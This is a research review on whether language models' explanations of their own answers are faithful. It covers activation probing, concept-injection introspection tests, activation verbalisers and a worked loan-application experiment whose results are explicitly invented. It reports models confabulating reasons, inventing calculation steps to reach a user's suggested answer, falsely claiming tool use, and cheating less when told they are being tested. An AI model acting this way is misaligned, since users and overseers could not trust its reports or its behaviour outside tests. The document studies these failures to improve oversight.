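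The method helped less with questions about social stereotypes. The correlation barely changed for Qwen3.5 9B (0.78 to 0.79) and rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma, with wide uncertainty. One reason is that Qwen3.5 9B cited different facts each time it answered, so a fact that remained after the deletion could affect the new answer without appearing in the new explanation. The method also can't correct an explanation that cites something irrelevant, and it may delete a relevant fact that the first explanation omitted.

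Luo and colleagues' results also show that measures of faithfulness can disagree. When they told the models to ignore the user's opinion, the share of hint-driven answers in which the model acknowledged the hint fell from 22.5% to 1.9% for Qwen and from 12% to 0% for Gemma. Yet the correlation between effects and mentions improved for both models. The instruction probably stopped the hint from affecting many answers, but when the models still followed the hint, they rarely said so. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* introduces FaithMATE, a framework for studying whether training a model to do better on one faithfulness measure improves its results on others.

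### Whether self-explanations have any special standing

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model explains an answer by predicting more text, as it does for any other output, without consulting the training data, weights or internal activations that produced the answer. In Sarkar's view, the explanation therefore can't reflect that process, even if the user requests both in the same prompt. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe.

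Sarkar gives the example of two New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT said it was. Sarkar still thinks exoplanations can help people think critically. He suggests that when a user asks for an explanation, the software could reply that it can't explain its own behaviour and then offer arguments for and against its answer.

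Mayne's *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, which summarises tests of seven models, also supports this scepticism. Suppose a model rates a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease, and would change its answer at 110. If asked what would have changed its answer, it might give 80, which is true but not very informative. When asked for the smallest change that would have altered their answer, models usually gave one that was too small to do so. A doctor who relied on such an answer might prescribe a treatment that made no difference to the predicted risk.

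A model's explanations can be accurate even though, as Sarkar rightly says, it has no record of its computation to read. The same weights produce both the choice and the report, so training can shape them together, as it seems to have done in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment. A model that explains an answer in the same conversation also draws on internal states it computed while processing that answer. It could therefore, in principle, have some access to its own workings, and researchers have begun to test for this by altering models' activations.

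Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Sarkar requires an explanation to describe the mechanism, such as the model's weights and activations. Mayne and colleagues require only that it help someone predict what the model will do. A driver who says "I braked because the light was red" meets their standard but not Sarkar's, since the driver knows nothing about the nerve signals involved.

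Self-explanations carry some information by the predictive standard, for the models and questions that Mayne and colleagues tested. The sceptics' stronger objection is that most of this information is not privileged, since another model can supply around nine-tenths of it. The information is also unreliable in individual cases. The explanations that left out gender or a user's hint were as fluent as any others, and these are the influences that a person checking for bias would most want to know about.

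A stricter version of the swap test could show whether the small remaining advantage comes from knowledge of the particular decision. The researcher would give the same model the question and its own earlier answer, but attribute the answer to someone else and ask why that person might have given it. The model would have the same general beliefs in both conditions, so if its ordinary self-explanations still predicted its behaviour better, those beliefs alone could not explain the difference.

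## Evidence from inside the model

To be more than a guess, a model's explanation of a particular answer must depend on the computation that produced that answer. Researchers can look for this dependence by recording the network's internal activity as it writes, or by changing that activity and checking whether the explanation changes too.

### Reading and altering activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing a text. They differ from token to token, while the weights stay fixed during a conversation. At each layer, a large language model computes thousands of activations for each token, and later layers use them.

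Probes and sparse autoencoders read activations, and some newer tools use a second language model to describe them in words. Researchers can also change activations and let the computation continue. To inject the concept of bread, for example, they record the activations when the model processes a request about bread, subtract a baseline and add the difference back in during another task:

concept vector = activations for the concept − baseline activations

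new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

Reading a model's activations shows only what information they contain. A probe might find a patient's age in them even if age had no effect on the diagnosis. Altering activations can show that the information affects the output, but it may put the network into a state it would never reach on its own.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

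In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, solved maths problems with written steps. They drew diagrams of how internal features influenced one another and the next word. For a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the diagram showed that the model used the square root of 64, which is 8, to get 0.8, so the written step matched the computation.

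Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model couldn't calculate directly. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The next step multiplied the cosine by 5, so a final answer of 4 required a cosine of 0.8. The diagram showed that the model had divided 4 by 5 and then presented the result as the cosine. The true value is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, or 0.92 if it is in degrees. A reader with a calculator could see that 0.8 was wrong, but not that the model had derived it from the user's answer. When the user didn't suggest an answer, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the diagram showed no sign of a real calculation.

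The researchers tested the diagrams by suppressing the features involved in the division, which made the model less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's suggestion in the cosine problem, the model changed its written steps to reach each new suggestion. When they did the same in the square-root problem, the model still found the correct answer.

Changing the user's hint would have been enough to show that the steps depended on it, and this requires no access to activations. The diagram also shows how the hint produced the false step. However, it doesn't explain why the model used the hint, and the method may have missed some of the computation. The researchers also had a clear idea of what to look for, so these examples can't show how often models reason backwards.

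Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, trained probes on activations from before the chain of thought. They report that models trained to follow instructions often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. The later reasoning may still describe the decision correctly.

### Asking a model whether it notices an injection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) used concept injection to test whether models can report on their activations. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to report an injection before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and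 injection strength.

The trials without an injection are the null condition. Anthropic's publicly released models reported an injected thought in 0 of 100 such trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3% at 95% confidence. If the 20% rate of correct reports is accurate, a correct report on a trial with an injection is at least six times as likely as a false alarm on a trial without one.

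Results from other models show why this control is necessary. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic trained to avoid refusals often reported thoughts that nobody had injected. Models that had only learned to predict text also had many false alarms. When Lindsey subtracted those false alarms from their successes, none of these models scored above zero.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. When the prompt asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one. Only two of the 50 replies after an injection suggested that the model had recognised what was happening.

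To rule out a general tendency to answer yes, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model did not answer yes more often. He also injected random vectors, which had no known meaning. These had to be stronger than the concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 in 100. It described these as being about things such as mirrors, water or Pennsylvania. The model correctly reported that something had been injected, but it had probably made up the content.

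Even a successful report may include invented details. After an injection based on text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 correctly mentioned loudness or shouting, but it also described the thought as "overly intense". The experiment can't show whether that description reflects anything in the activations.

### Making a planted answer seem intended

Lindsey also used injection in a test that resembles a choice swap. The model read a sentence and had to say the first word that came to mind, but the researchers filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. When they asked whether it had meant to say the word, the model usually said it was an accident.

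The researchers then ran the test again, but injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the reply. The model often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the concept after the planted word did not have a similar effect. The model therefore seems to have used its earlier activations as well as the visible text to judge whether it had meant the word.

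This is evidence of a link between a model's internal state and its account of its own behaviour. But researchers used the same link to make the model claim responsibility for a word it had not chosen. Its explanation was still a confabulation, because the researchers had supplied both the word and the concept.

### Detecting a change without knowing what it was

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test on two large open models using 821 concepts. The table shows the highest rates at any layer, excluding incoherent replies.

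| Model | Detected an injection | Named the concept correctly | False alarms without injection | Wrong guesses that were "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 | 21.3% |

The models detected many more injections than they could identify. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, most often an apple. If the models had partial knowledge of the content, these guesses should have been related to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something unusual has happened without knowing what it was, and then guess the content. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people fill in their reasons afterwards.

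Another experiment supports this distinction. The researchers made each model say the concept word, such as "Bread", before the question about injected thoughts. This raised Qwen's correct identification rate by up to 17.7 percentage points, but its detection rate by at most 11.4. The models still gave no false alarms, so the odd word alone did not make them report an injection.

The zero false-alarm rates make the models look more reliable than they were. In one setting where Qwen detected injections well, an injection also made it say in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agree in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its detection rate, so a tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain its detections. At many other layers, though, the models were as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that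 they had. A good test therefore needs two null conditions, one that removes the injection and one that keeps it but asks about something false.

The models' answers can also understate what their activations contain. When the models wrongly denied an injection, their middle-layer activations often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than without an injection, but later layers suppressed this signal.

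### What a model could read from the prompt

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such results may show only that models can detect anomalies in general. They added a condition in which they changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with a particular concept. Llama 3.1 70B often reported these cases as injections. When asked to choose between a change to the text, a change to its activations and no change, it performed near chance. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish the two kinds of change.

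This seriously weakens the claim that models recognise changes to their activations as such. But a prompt about an obsession with bread also changes the activations, so a model that reports an unusual thought may be wrong only about the thought's source. The researchers also couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which models seemed to read their own activations. The original researchers had trained a probe to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence described unethical behaviour. They used the probe's output to label example sentences, and the model learned to predict the labels of new ones. But someone without access to the activations could also predict the labels by judging whether the behaviour was wrong.

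To remove this shortcut, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The probe's output still depended on the activations, but no longer on whether the behaviour was ethical. The models' accuracy then fell close to what they would have scored by always giving the more common label. This shows that their original success could have come from the sentences. It doesn't prove that models have no access to their activations, because a model might be able to report a meaningful property of those activations but not an arbitrary one.

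Part of the disagreement is about what introspection means. Singh and colleagues reserve the word for a separate process that monitors the model's other processing. They point out that every answer depends on activations, yet nobody says a model is introspecting when it labels a film review as positive. An explanation can be faithful without introspection in this strong sense.

### Causal bypassing

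A report of an internal state can be accurate even if the state didn't cause it. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug that raises blood pressure, along with a leaflet that says so. The patient may read the leaflet and correctly report high blood pressure without having felt any change. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, uses the term "causal bypassing" for cases like this, where an experimenter's intervention changes both the state and the report, but the state doesn't cause the report.

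Training may have had this effect in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment. A model trained to take risks might keep calling itself risk-seeking even if its preferences later changed. A hint in a prompt might likewise influence the answer and separately cause the model to mention the hint. Its explanation would then be correct, but might not be correct in other situations.

Injecting the concept of bread can make a model mention bread without any introspection, so naming the concept is weak evidence that the model introspected. The post argues that detecting the injection is stronger evidence, since the concept of bread has nothing to do with being injected. A reader objected in the comments that steering a model towards a concept might make it more likely to say things that let it mention the concept, such as "yes, I detect a thought".

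Lindsey tested this by telling the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then mention the injected concept after either answer, but it still detected an injection in 18% of 50 trials. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out. One commenter suggested a stronger test, asking about a concept other than the injected one, so that saying yes wouldn't make it easier for the model to mention the injected concept.

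### Finding mirages in activations

*Mirage Probes* tested whether activations can show if a model used the image it was given. The researchers asked the same question with and without the image. They labelled an answer a mirage if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, and not a mirage if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. They then reworded questions slightly to find pairs about the same image in which only one version produced a mirage.

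On these pairs, a simple probe classified 72% of answers correctly for the 2-billion-parameter Ovis2.5 and 61% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes that used the difference between paired activations reached 92% and 77%. These probes are less useful in practice, because a user checking a single answer has no matching pair.

The labels are also only a proxy, because a model that can answer a question without the image may still use the image when it has one. The probes may therefore detect whether the model can answer a question without an image, rather than whether it ignored the image it was given.

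The results varied between collections of questions, so the researchers proposed two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the text. In the other, it represents a false image internally and answers as if it had seen that image. If they are right, removing clues from the questions would prevent only the first kind. The researchers did not alter the activations to test whether the two kinds have different causes.

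### Tools that describe activations in words

A probe tests for one property chosen in advance, but a verbaliser can describe activations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to turn activations into text and another to turn the text back into activations. They rewarded the first model when the second reconstructed the original activations accurately. The descriptions often contained false details, such as the name of a king who did not appear in the input text, but usually got the general theme right.

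A verbaliser is itself a language model, so it can produce a fluent description without using much information from the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two methods on factual questions, such as what a country's currency is. They compared each method with a baseline model that received the original text but no activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and the trained verbaliser were each right 64% of the time, and the untrained verbaliser was right 38% of the time. For a Mistral model, the baseline was right 68% of the time, the trained verbaliser 61% and the untrained one 27%. In another experiment, verbalisers often answered with facts that they had learned but the target model had not.

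Another null test uses unrelated activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models each trained on a different hidden word, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned the wrong one. This was rare for most words, but for Qwen2.5 7B, "book" appeared in 40% of descriptions of models trained on other words. Even if every description of the model trained on "book" mentioned it, the word would be only 2.5 times as frequent there as in descriptions of the other models (100% / 40%).

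Accurate reconstruction doesn't make a description true either. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers trained a verbaliser on deliberately false descriptions, then rewarded it for accurate reconstruction. It explained 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for a normally trained version, even though 99.3% of its claims about the text were implausible. This is possibly because both versions quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough to reconstruct much of the activations. Only 7.6% of the normal version's claims were plausible, but both models were small. Anthropic's verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, at 64% for claims about themes and 24% for details.

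A verbaliser's own confidence may not reveal such errors. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, studied activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles' stated confidence was useless, but agreement among 20 sampled answers was informative. If a verbaliser does not mention a concept, that is also only weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes cases where a probe can find a concept that the oracle does not mention.

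*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make activation verbalization easier to inspect. A tool first reconstructs the source text from an activation, then a separate model answers questions about the reconstruction. This recovered more of the source text's content than earlier methods, but even a good reconstruction doesn't show how the original model used the text.

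A stricter null task would give verbalisers random numbers instead of activations and let them answer that they found nothing recognisable. If they still described the noise plausibly, that would be a warning, much like the good scores that features in random networks received in the experiment by Heap and colleagues. The positive control would use activations from a text whose content the researchers knew.

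### Whether these tools help predict behaviour

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading activations helps explain ordinary behaviour. Its system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected replies and then edits the prompts to find out what caused them. In one example, Gemma 3 27B was asked to describe a line of code that produces random whole numbers from 2 to 11, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. When CHIVE renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the error.

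The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would substantially change the behaviour. In some conditions, Opus could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. Its predictions were no better with any of these tools than when it only read the conversation. The same was true when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions.

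The tools changed some predictions, but misleading or missing information offset the improvements. Their output usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which Opus could already see, but not the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The same kinds of tools helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide a secret word or an unusual goal. A hidden word is easy to spot if it appears in the activations but nowhere in the conversation. But the cause of ordinary behaviour is often a visible feature of the prompt, so finding that feature in the activations doesn't show that it affected the behaviour.

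Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change their own replies. The models improved, but the improvement did not require privileged access. When the researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about each other, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for a model's own explanations therefore doesn't appear in every kind of test.

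Because the correct answers in CHIVE come from editing prompts, the test can't measure how useful the tools are when no suitable edit exists. For example, a model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested, and researchers may be unable to write a dangerous scenario realistic enough to remove the suspicion. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a summary of the CHIVE work, describes internal evidence as more promising in such cases, but recommends treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

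Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their tool reported a suspicion of being tested more often in test conversations than in real use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. This pattern would be expected if the tool detected the model's suspicion, but also if it merely recognised that the conversation looked like a test. Researchers could distinguish the two by comparing the tool with a model given only the conversation. To find out whether a suspicion affected the model's behaviour, they would also have to suppress it in the activations and see whether the behaviour changed.

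## A worked design that separates reasons from rationalisation

A researcher can misread any single test of a model's answers, but can combine several tests in one experiment. This section illustrates such an experiment with two imaginary models and invented results.

This design uses loan applications, where unfaithful explanations can do real harm. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives the example of a dental hygienist earning $55,816, with a credit score of 584, who wanted to borrow $3,064. The model leaned towards approval, citing low debts and a stable profession. When the same financial details came in an application full of grammatical errors, it refused, giving the reason that the credit score was too low. The quoted reasoning doesn't mention grammar in either case. Both explanations contain relevant facts, so a loan officer who read only one of them would have little reason to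 doubt it.

### Four versions of the same task

The researcher writes 200 pairs of loan applications. Each application states six independently varied facts, including income, debts, savings and years in the current job. Each prompt shows the model 20 example pairs, with a mark beside one applicant in each. The model then predicts which applicant in a new pair has the mark, and explains its choice. Every prompt also states that the model may say it had no particular reason, or that something in the request is wrong.

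In Arm A, the mark always goes to the applicant who has been in their current job longer. Most people would look first at income or debts, so a model is unlikely to guess this rule without using the examples.

Arm B uses the same pairs, but coin flips decide the marks, both in the examples and in the new pair. Some rules will still seem to work by luck. In about 22% of prompts, at least one of the six facts will match 15 or more of the 20 flips, counting both "more" and "less" of that fact as possible rules.

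In Arm C, the examples follow the rule from Arm A, but the two new applicants are identical except for an arbitrary file number. The model sees each pair in both orders. If it picks the first-listed applicant both times, the order probably caused the choice.

Arm D repeats Arm A, except that the model first gives only its choice. The user then says that the model chose the other applicant and asks why. In a control, the user reports the choice correctly. The original choice stays in the conversation, so the model can check it.

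| Arm | Faithful and grounded reporter | Rationaliser |
|---|---|---|
| A: known rule | "I chose her because she has been in her job longer, like the marked applicants in the examples." | May say exactly the same, whatever decided the choice. |
| B: coin flips | "I can't see a reliable pattern, so I guessed." | "The marked applicants tend to have lower debts." |
| C: identical applicants | "They are the same, so my choice was arbitrary." | "He has the stronger financial record." |
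| D: reversed choice | "I chose the other applicant." | "I chose him because of his higher savings." |

A harder version of Arm D would also edit the conversation so that nothing in it contradicted the user. The models in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* stuck with whichever choice the conversation recorded, and when the researchers had also inserted a reason, the models gave it. Without a recorded reason, a model may still write one to fit the choice.

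### Three measures

The first measure is the abstention rate, the share of replies that report no pattern, no difference or no such choice. Abstaining is right in Arms B, C and D but wrong in Arm A.

The second measure is whether changing the cited fact changes the choice. If the model cites years in the job, the researcher swaps those years between the two applicants and asks again. As a control, the researcher swaps a fact the model did not cite.

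An experiment in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) shows why this control is needed. Llama 3.1 8B had to say which film's director died later, and it rejected *The Hole in the Wall* on the grounds that its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the director's death, the model switched to that film. Adding an unrelated sentence of similar length didn't change its answer.

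Across three models choosing among four options, the missing fact changed choices more often than an unrelated sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57. The effect was not significant with three other models or with six options. In Rastogi's strongest result, the same irrelevant sentence drew more choices to an option when the model had just rejected that option than when the model had not mentioned it. A control edit therefore has to be in the same place as the real one.

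The third measure is whether an observer, also a language model, predicts the model's choices for slightly altered pairs better with the model's own explanation than with another model's. The alterations should change ordinary facts as well as sensitive ones. In the income data that Mayne and colleagues used, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead every predictor when education changed, but changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference.

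*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that AI observers can bypass the explanation. To check for this, the researcher can give the observer explanations from unrelated pairs. If the observer's accuracy doesn't fall, it probably isn't using the explanations.

### Results for two imaginary models

Suppose that readers rate the explanations of two models, Alder and Birch, as equally fluent.

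| Invented result | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency, from 1 to 5 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| **Arm A (known rule)** | | |
| Chose correctly | 92% | 91% |
| Abstained from giving a reason | 4% | 3% |
| Switched when cited fact changed / other fact changed | 86% / 7% | 84% / 8% |
| Observer correct with own explanation / another model's | 88% / 87% | 87% / 87% |
| **Arm B (coin flips)** | | |
| Said there was no pattern | 71% | 95% |
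| Switched when cited fact changed / other fact changed | 66% / 14% | Too few cases |
| Observer correct with own explanation / another model's | 61% / 58% | 55% / 55% |
| **Arm C (identical applicants)** | | |
| Said the choice was arbitrary | 93% | 34% |
| **Arm D (reversed choice)** | | |
| Corrected the user | 96% | 39% |
| Wrongly disputed a correct report (control) | 2% | 1% |

Arm A doesn't separate the models, because both followed the rule and cited it. Another model could infer the same rule from the examples, so its explanations helped the observer about as much as the model's own.

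Birch looks better in Arm B, where it named a pattern in only 10 of the 200 prompts, compared with 58 for Alder. Birch is more useful for finding out whether the examples contain a rule, because it gave a reason in 97% of prompts with a rule and 5% of those without, a ratio of about 19. Alder's ratio was 3.3 (96% / 29%). But when Alder named a pattern, changing the cited fact usually changed its choice. Most of those explanations were therefore right about how Alder chose, even though the coin flips had no pattern. Birch's 10 explanations are too few for the same test.

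In Arm C, Birch gave reasons for preferring one of two identical applicants 66% of the time. This isn't conclusive evidence of rationalisation, because the question may have implied that one applicant had to be better. Alder's 93% isn't conclusive either, because a model that called every choice arbitrary would score 100%. In Arm D, Birch defended 61% of the choices it had not made, but it may have been deferring to the user.

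These excuses are much weaker when the arms are considered together. Birch rejected the assumption behind the question in 95% of the coin-flip prompts, so it is able to do that. Deference to a false claim can't explain the results with identical applicants, because the user made no claim about which one Birch had chosen. Alder doesn't call every choice arbitrary, since it gave a reason for 96% of its choices in Arm A. The simplest remaining explanation is that Birch writes a reason to fit whichever answer it is asked to explain, but has learned to say "no pattern" when examples look random.

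The researcher could also ask Birch whether the two applications in Arm C differ. If the answer is no, Birch probably didn't misread them.

With 200 pairs, the margin of error for a rate near 50% is about 7 percentage points. The differences in Arms C and D are far too large to be due to chance, but Alder's 3-point advantage with the observer in Arm B could easily be luck. Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs to measure advantages of a similar size.

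The edits suggest that most of Birch's explanations in Arm A named the right fact. But Birch writes equally fluent explanations when no such fact influenced its answer, so a user can't rely on one without testing it.

### Training a model to say "no pattern"

Birch's good result in Arm B could come from training to abstain. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models trained to abstain on unanswerable questions. Training raised one small model's rate of correct abstention from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model then attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Arm A would detect a model that abstains this often, but not Birch, which abstains selectively.

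Training to abstain can carry over to new questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that also got better at refusing unanswerable questions from two collections it hadn't seen in training. But in *AbstentionBench* (2025), abstention ranged from near-perfect on one collection to near zero on another, so a good result in Arm B is weak evidence about Arm C.

A model can also abstain correctly and still misreport its reasons, as Matton and colleagues' bake-sale question showed. If Birch's supposed guesses in Arm B depended on which application had fewer spelling mistakes, the second measure would miss this, because Birch cited no fact for the researcher to change. To detect this, the researcher would have to edit features that the explanations leave out, such as spelling, and see whether the supposed guesses change.

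Developers can instead train the self-reports directly, and some evidence suggests that this works. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) taught a model to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For many coins, the model could produce realistic flips but could not state the probability. They then rewarded the model for reports that matched its own flips. On coins left out of this training, the R² between reports and flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement.

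The same method can change a model's behaviour to match its explanations. A rationalisation could then accurately describe the model's later choices, but it would still be false about the choice it was written to explain.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models to name the word that had most affected their answer, then blanked out that word to see whether the answer changed. When the larger of two models judged the sentiment of short texts, its answer changed in 25.5% of cases, up from 14.0% before training. Even after training, most of the named words did not determine the answer by themselves. Only one of the three styles of explanation improved on unfamiliar tasks.

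*Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that training models to admit errors also made them more honest in very different settings, including about hidden objectives. But those objectives were in the prompt, and the paper cautions that the result may not hold for objectives a model acquires in training.

Training on one measure of faithfulness may improve that measure without improving faithfulness. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes all existing measures as proxies and recommends using several. A developer who trains a model on tasks like Arm B should therefore reserve the other arms for testing.

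### Suspicion of being tested

Null tasks can look artificial, since a real lender would rarely ask which of two identical applicants to prefer. Recent models often suspect they are being tested, but this matters here only if it changes what they do.

Anthropic's audit of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model linked internal signs of suspicion to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic says little about how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

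Editing the prompt gives more direct evidence. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task.

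The loan experiment could include the same comparison by adding a line about testing to half the prompts in each arm. If Birch answered "no pattern" much more often with the line than without it, its result in Arm B would probably overstate its honesty in ordinary use. If the line made no difference, the result would be harder to interpret, because Birch might already be treating every prompt as a test.

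The researcher can also make the prompts less suspicious. Arms A and B look the same until the model compares the examples. In Arm D, the user can appear to have misremembered the choice. Arm C is harder to disguise, but the identical applicants could be made to look like an accidental duplicate among many ordinary pairs.

### Readers and fluent explanations

Fluent explanations can sway people who are asked to judge whether they are genuine. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed 125 people difficult science and maths problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. The participants had studied these subjects at school but could rarely solve the problems themselves, and they earned a bonus for judging the answers correctly.

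| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. The figures only partly support this. Both made people more willing to accept correct answers, but acceptance of wrong answers rose by only 4 points with one-sided arguments and did not rise with the reasoning text. Each group had 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers between them, so the 4-point rise could easily be chance, as could the 7-point fall when people saw arguments on both sides.

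The participants' ratings of the explanations are more relevant to faithfulness. They felt they learned most about R1's reasoning from the one-sided arguments, which a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written after seeing R1's answers. In 83% of cases, they said these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning text. In an earlier study that Palod and colleagues cite, people who saw one response at a time trusted unfaithful explanations as much as genuine ones.

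Explanations can still help people make decisions. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whether one party should trust another. With a model's explanations, their accuracy rose by 29% and their confidence by 25%. The experiment did not test whether the explanations described how the model had decided.

In the loan experiment, human readers should therefore record only which fact an explanation cites, if any, without knowing which model wrote it or which arm it came from. Software could do this instead, but it needs checking too. In 17.1% of the replies that could be checked, one of Rastogi's automatic rules for classifying replies recorded the option a model had just rejected as its choice. If the error had not been corrected, it would have increased the number of significant results from four to six.
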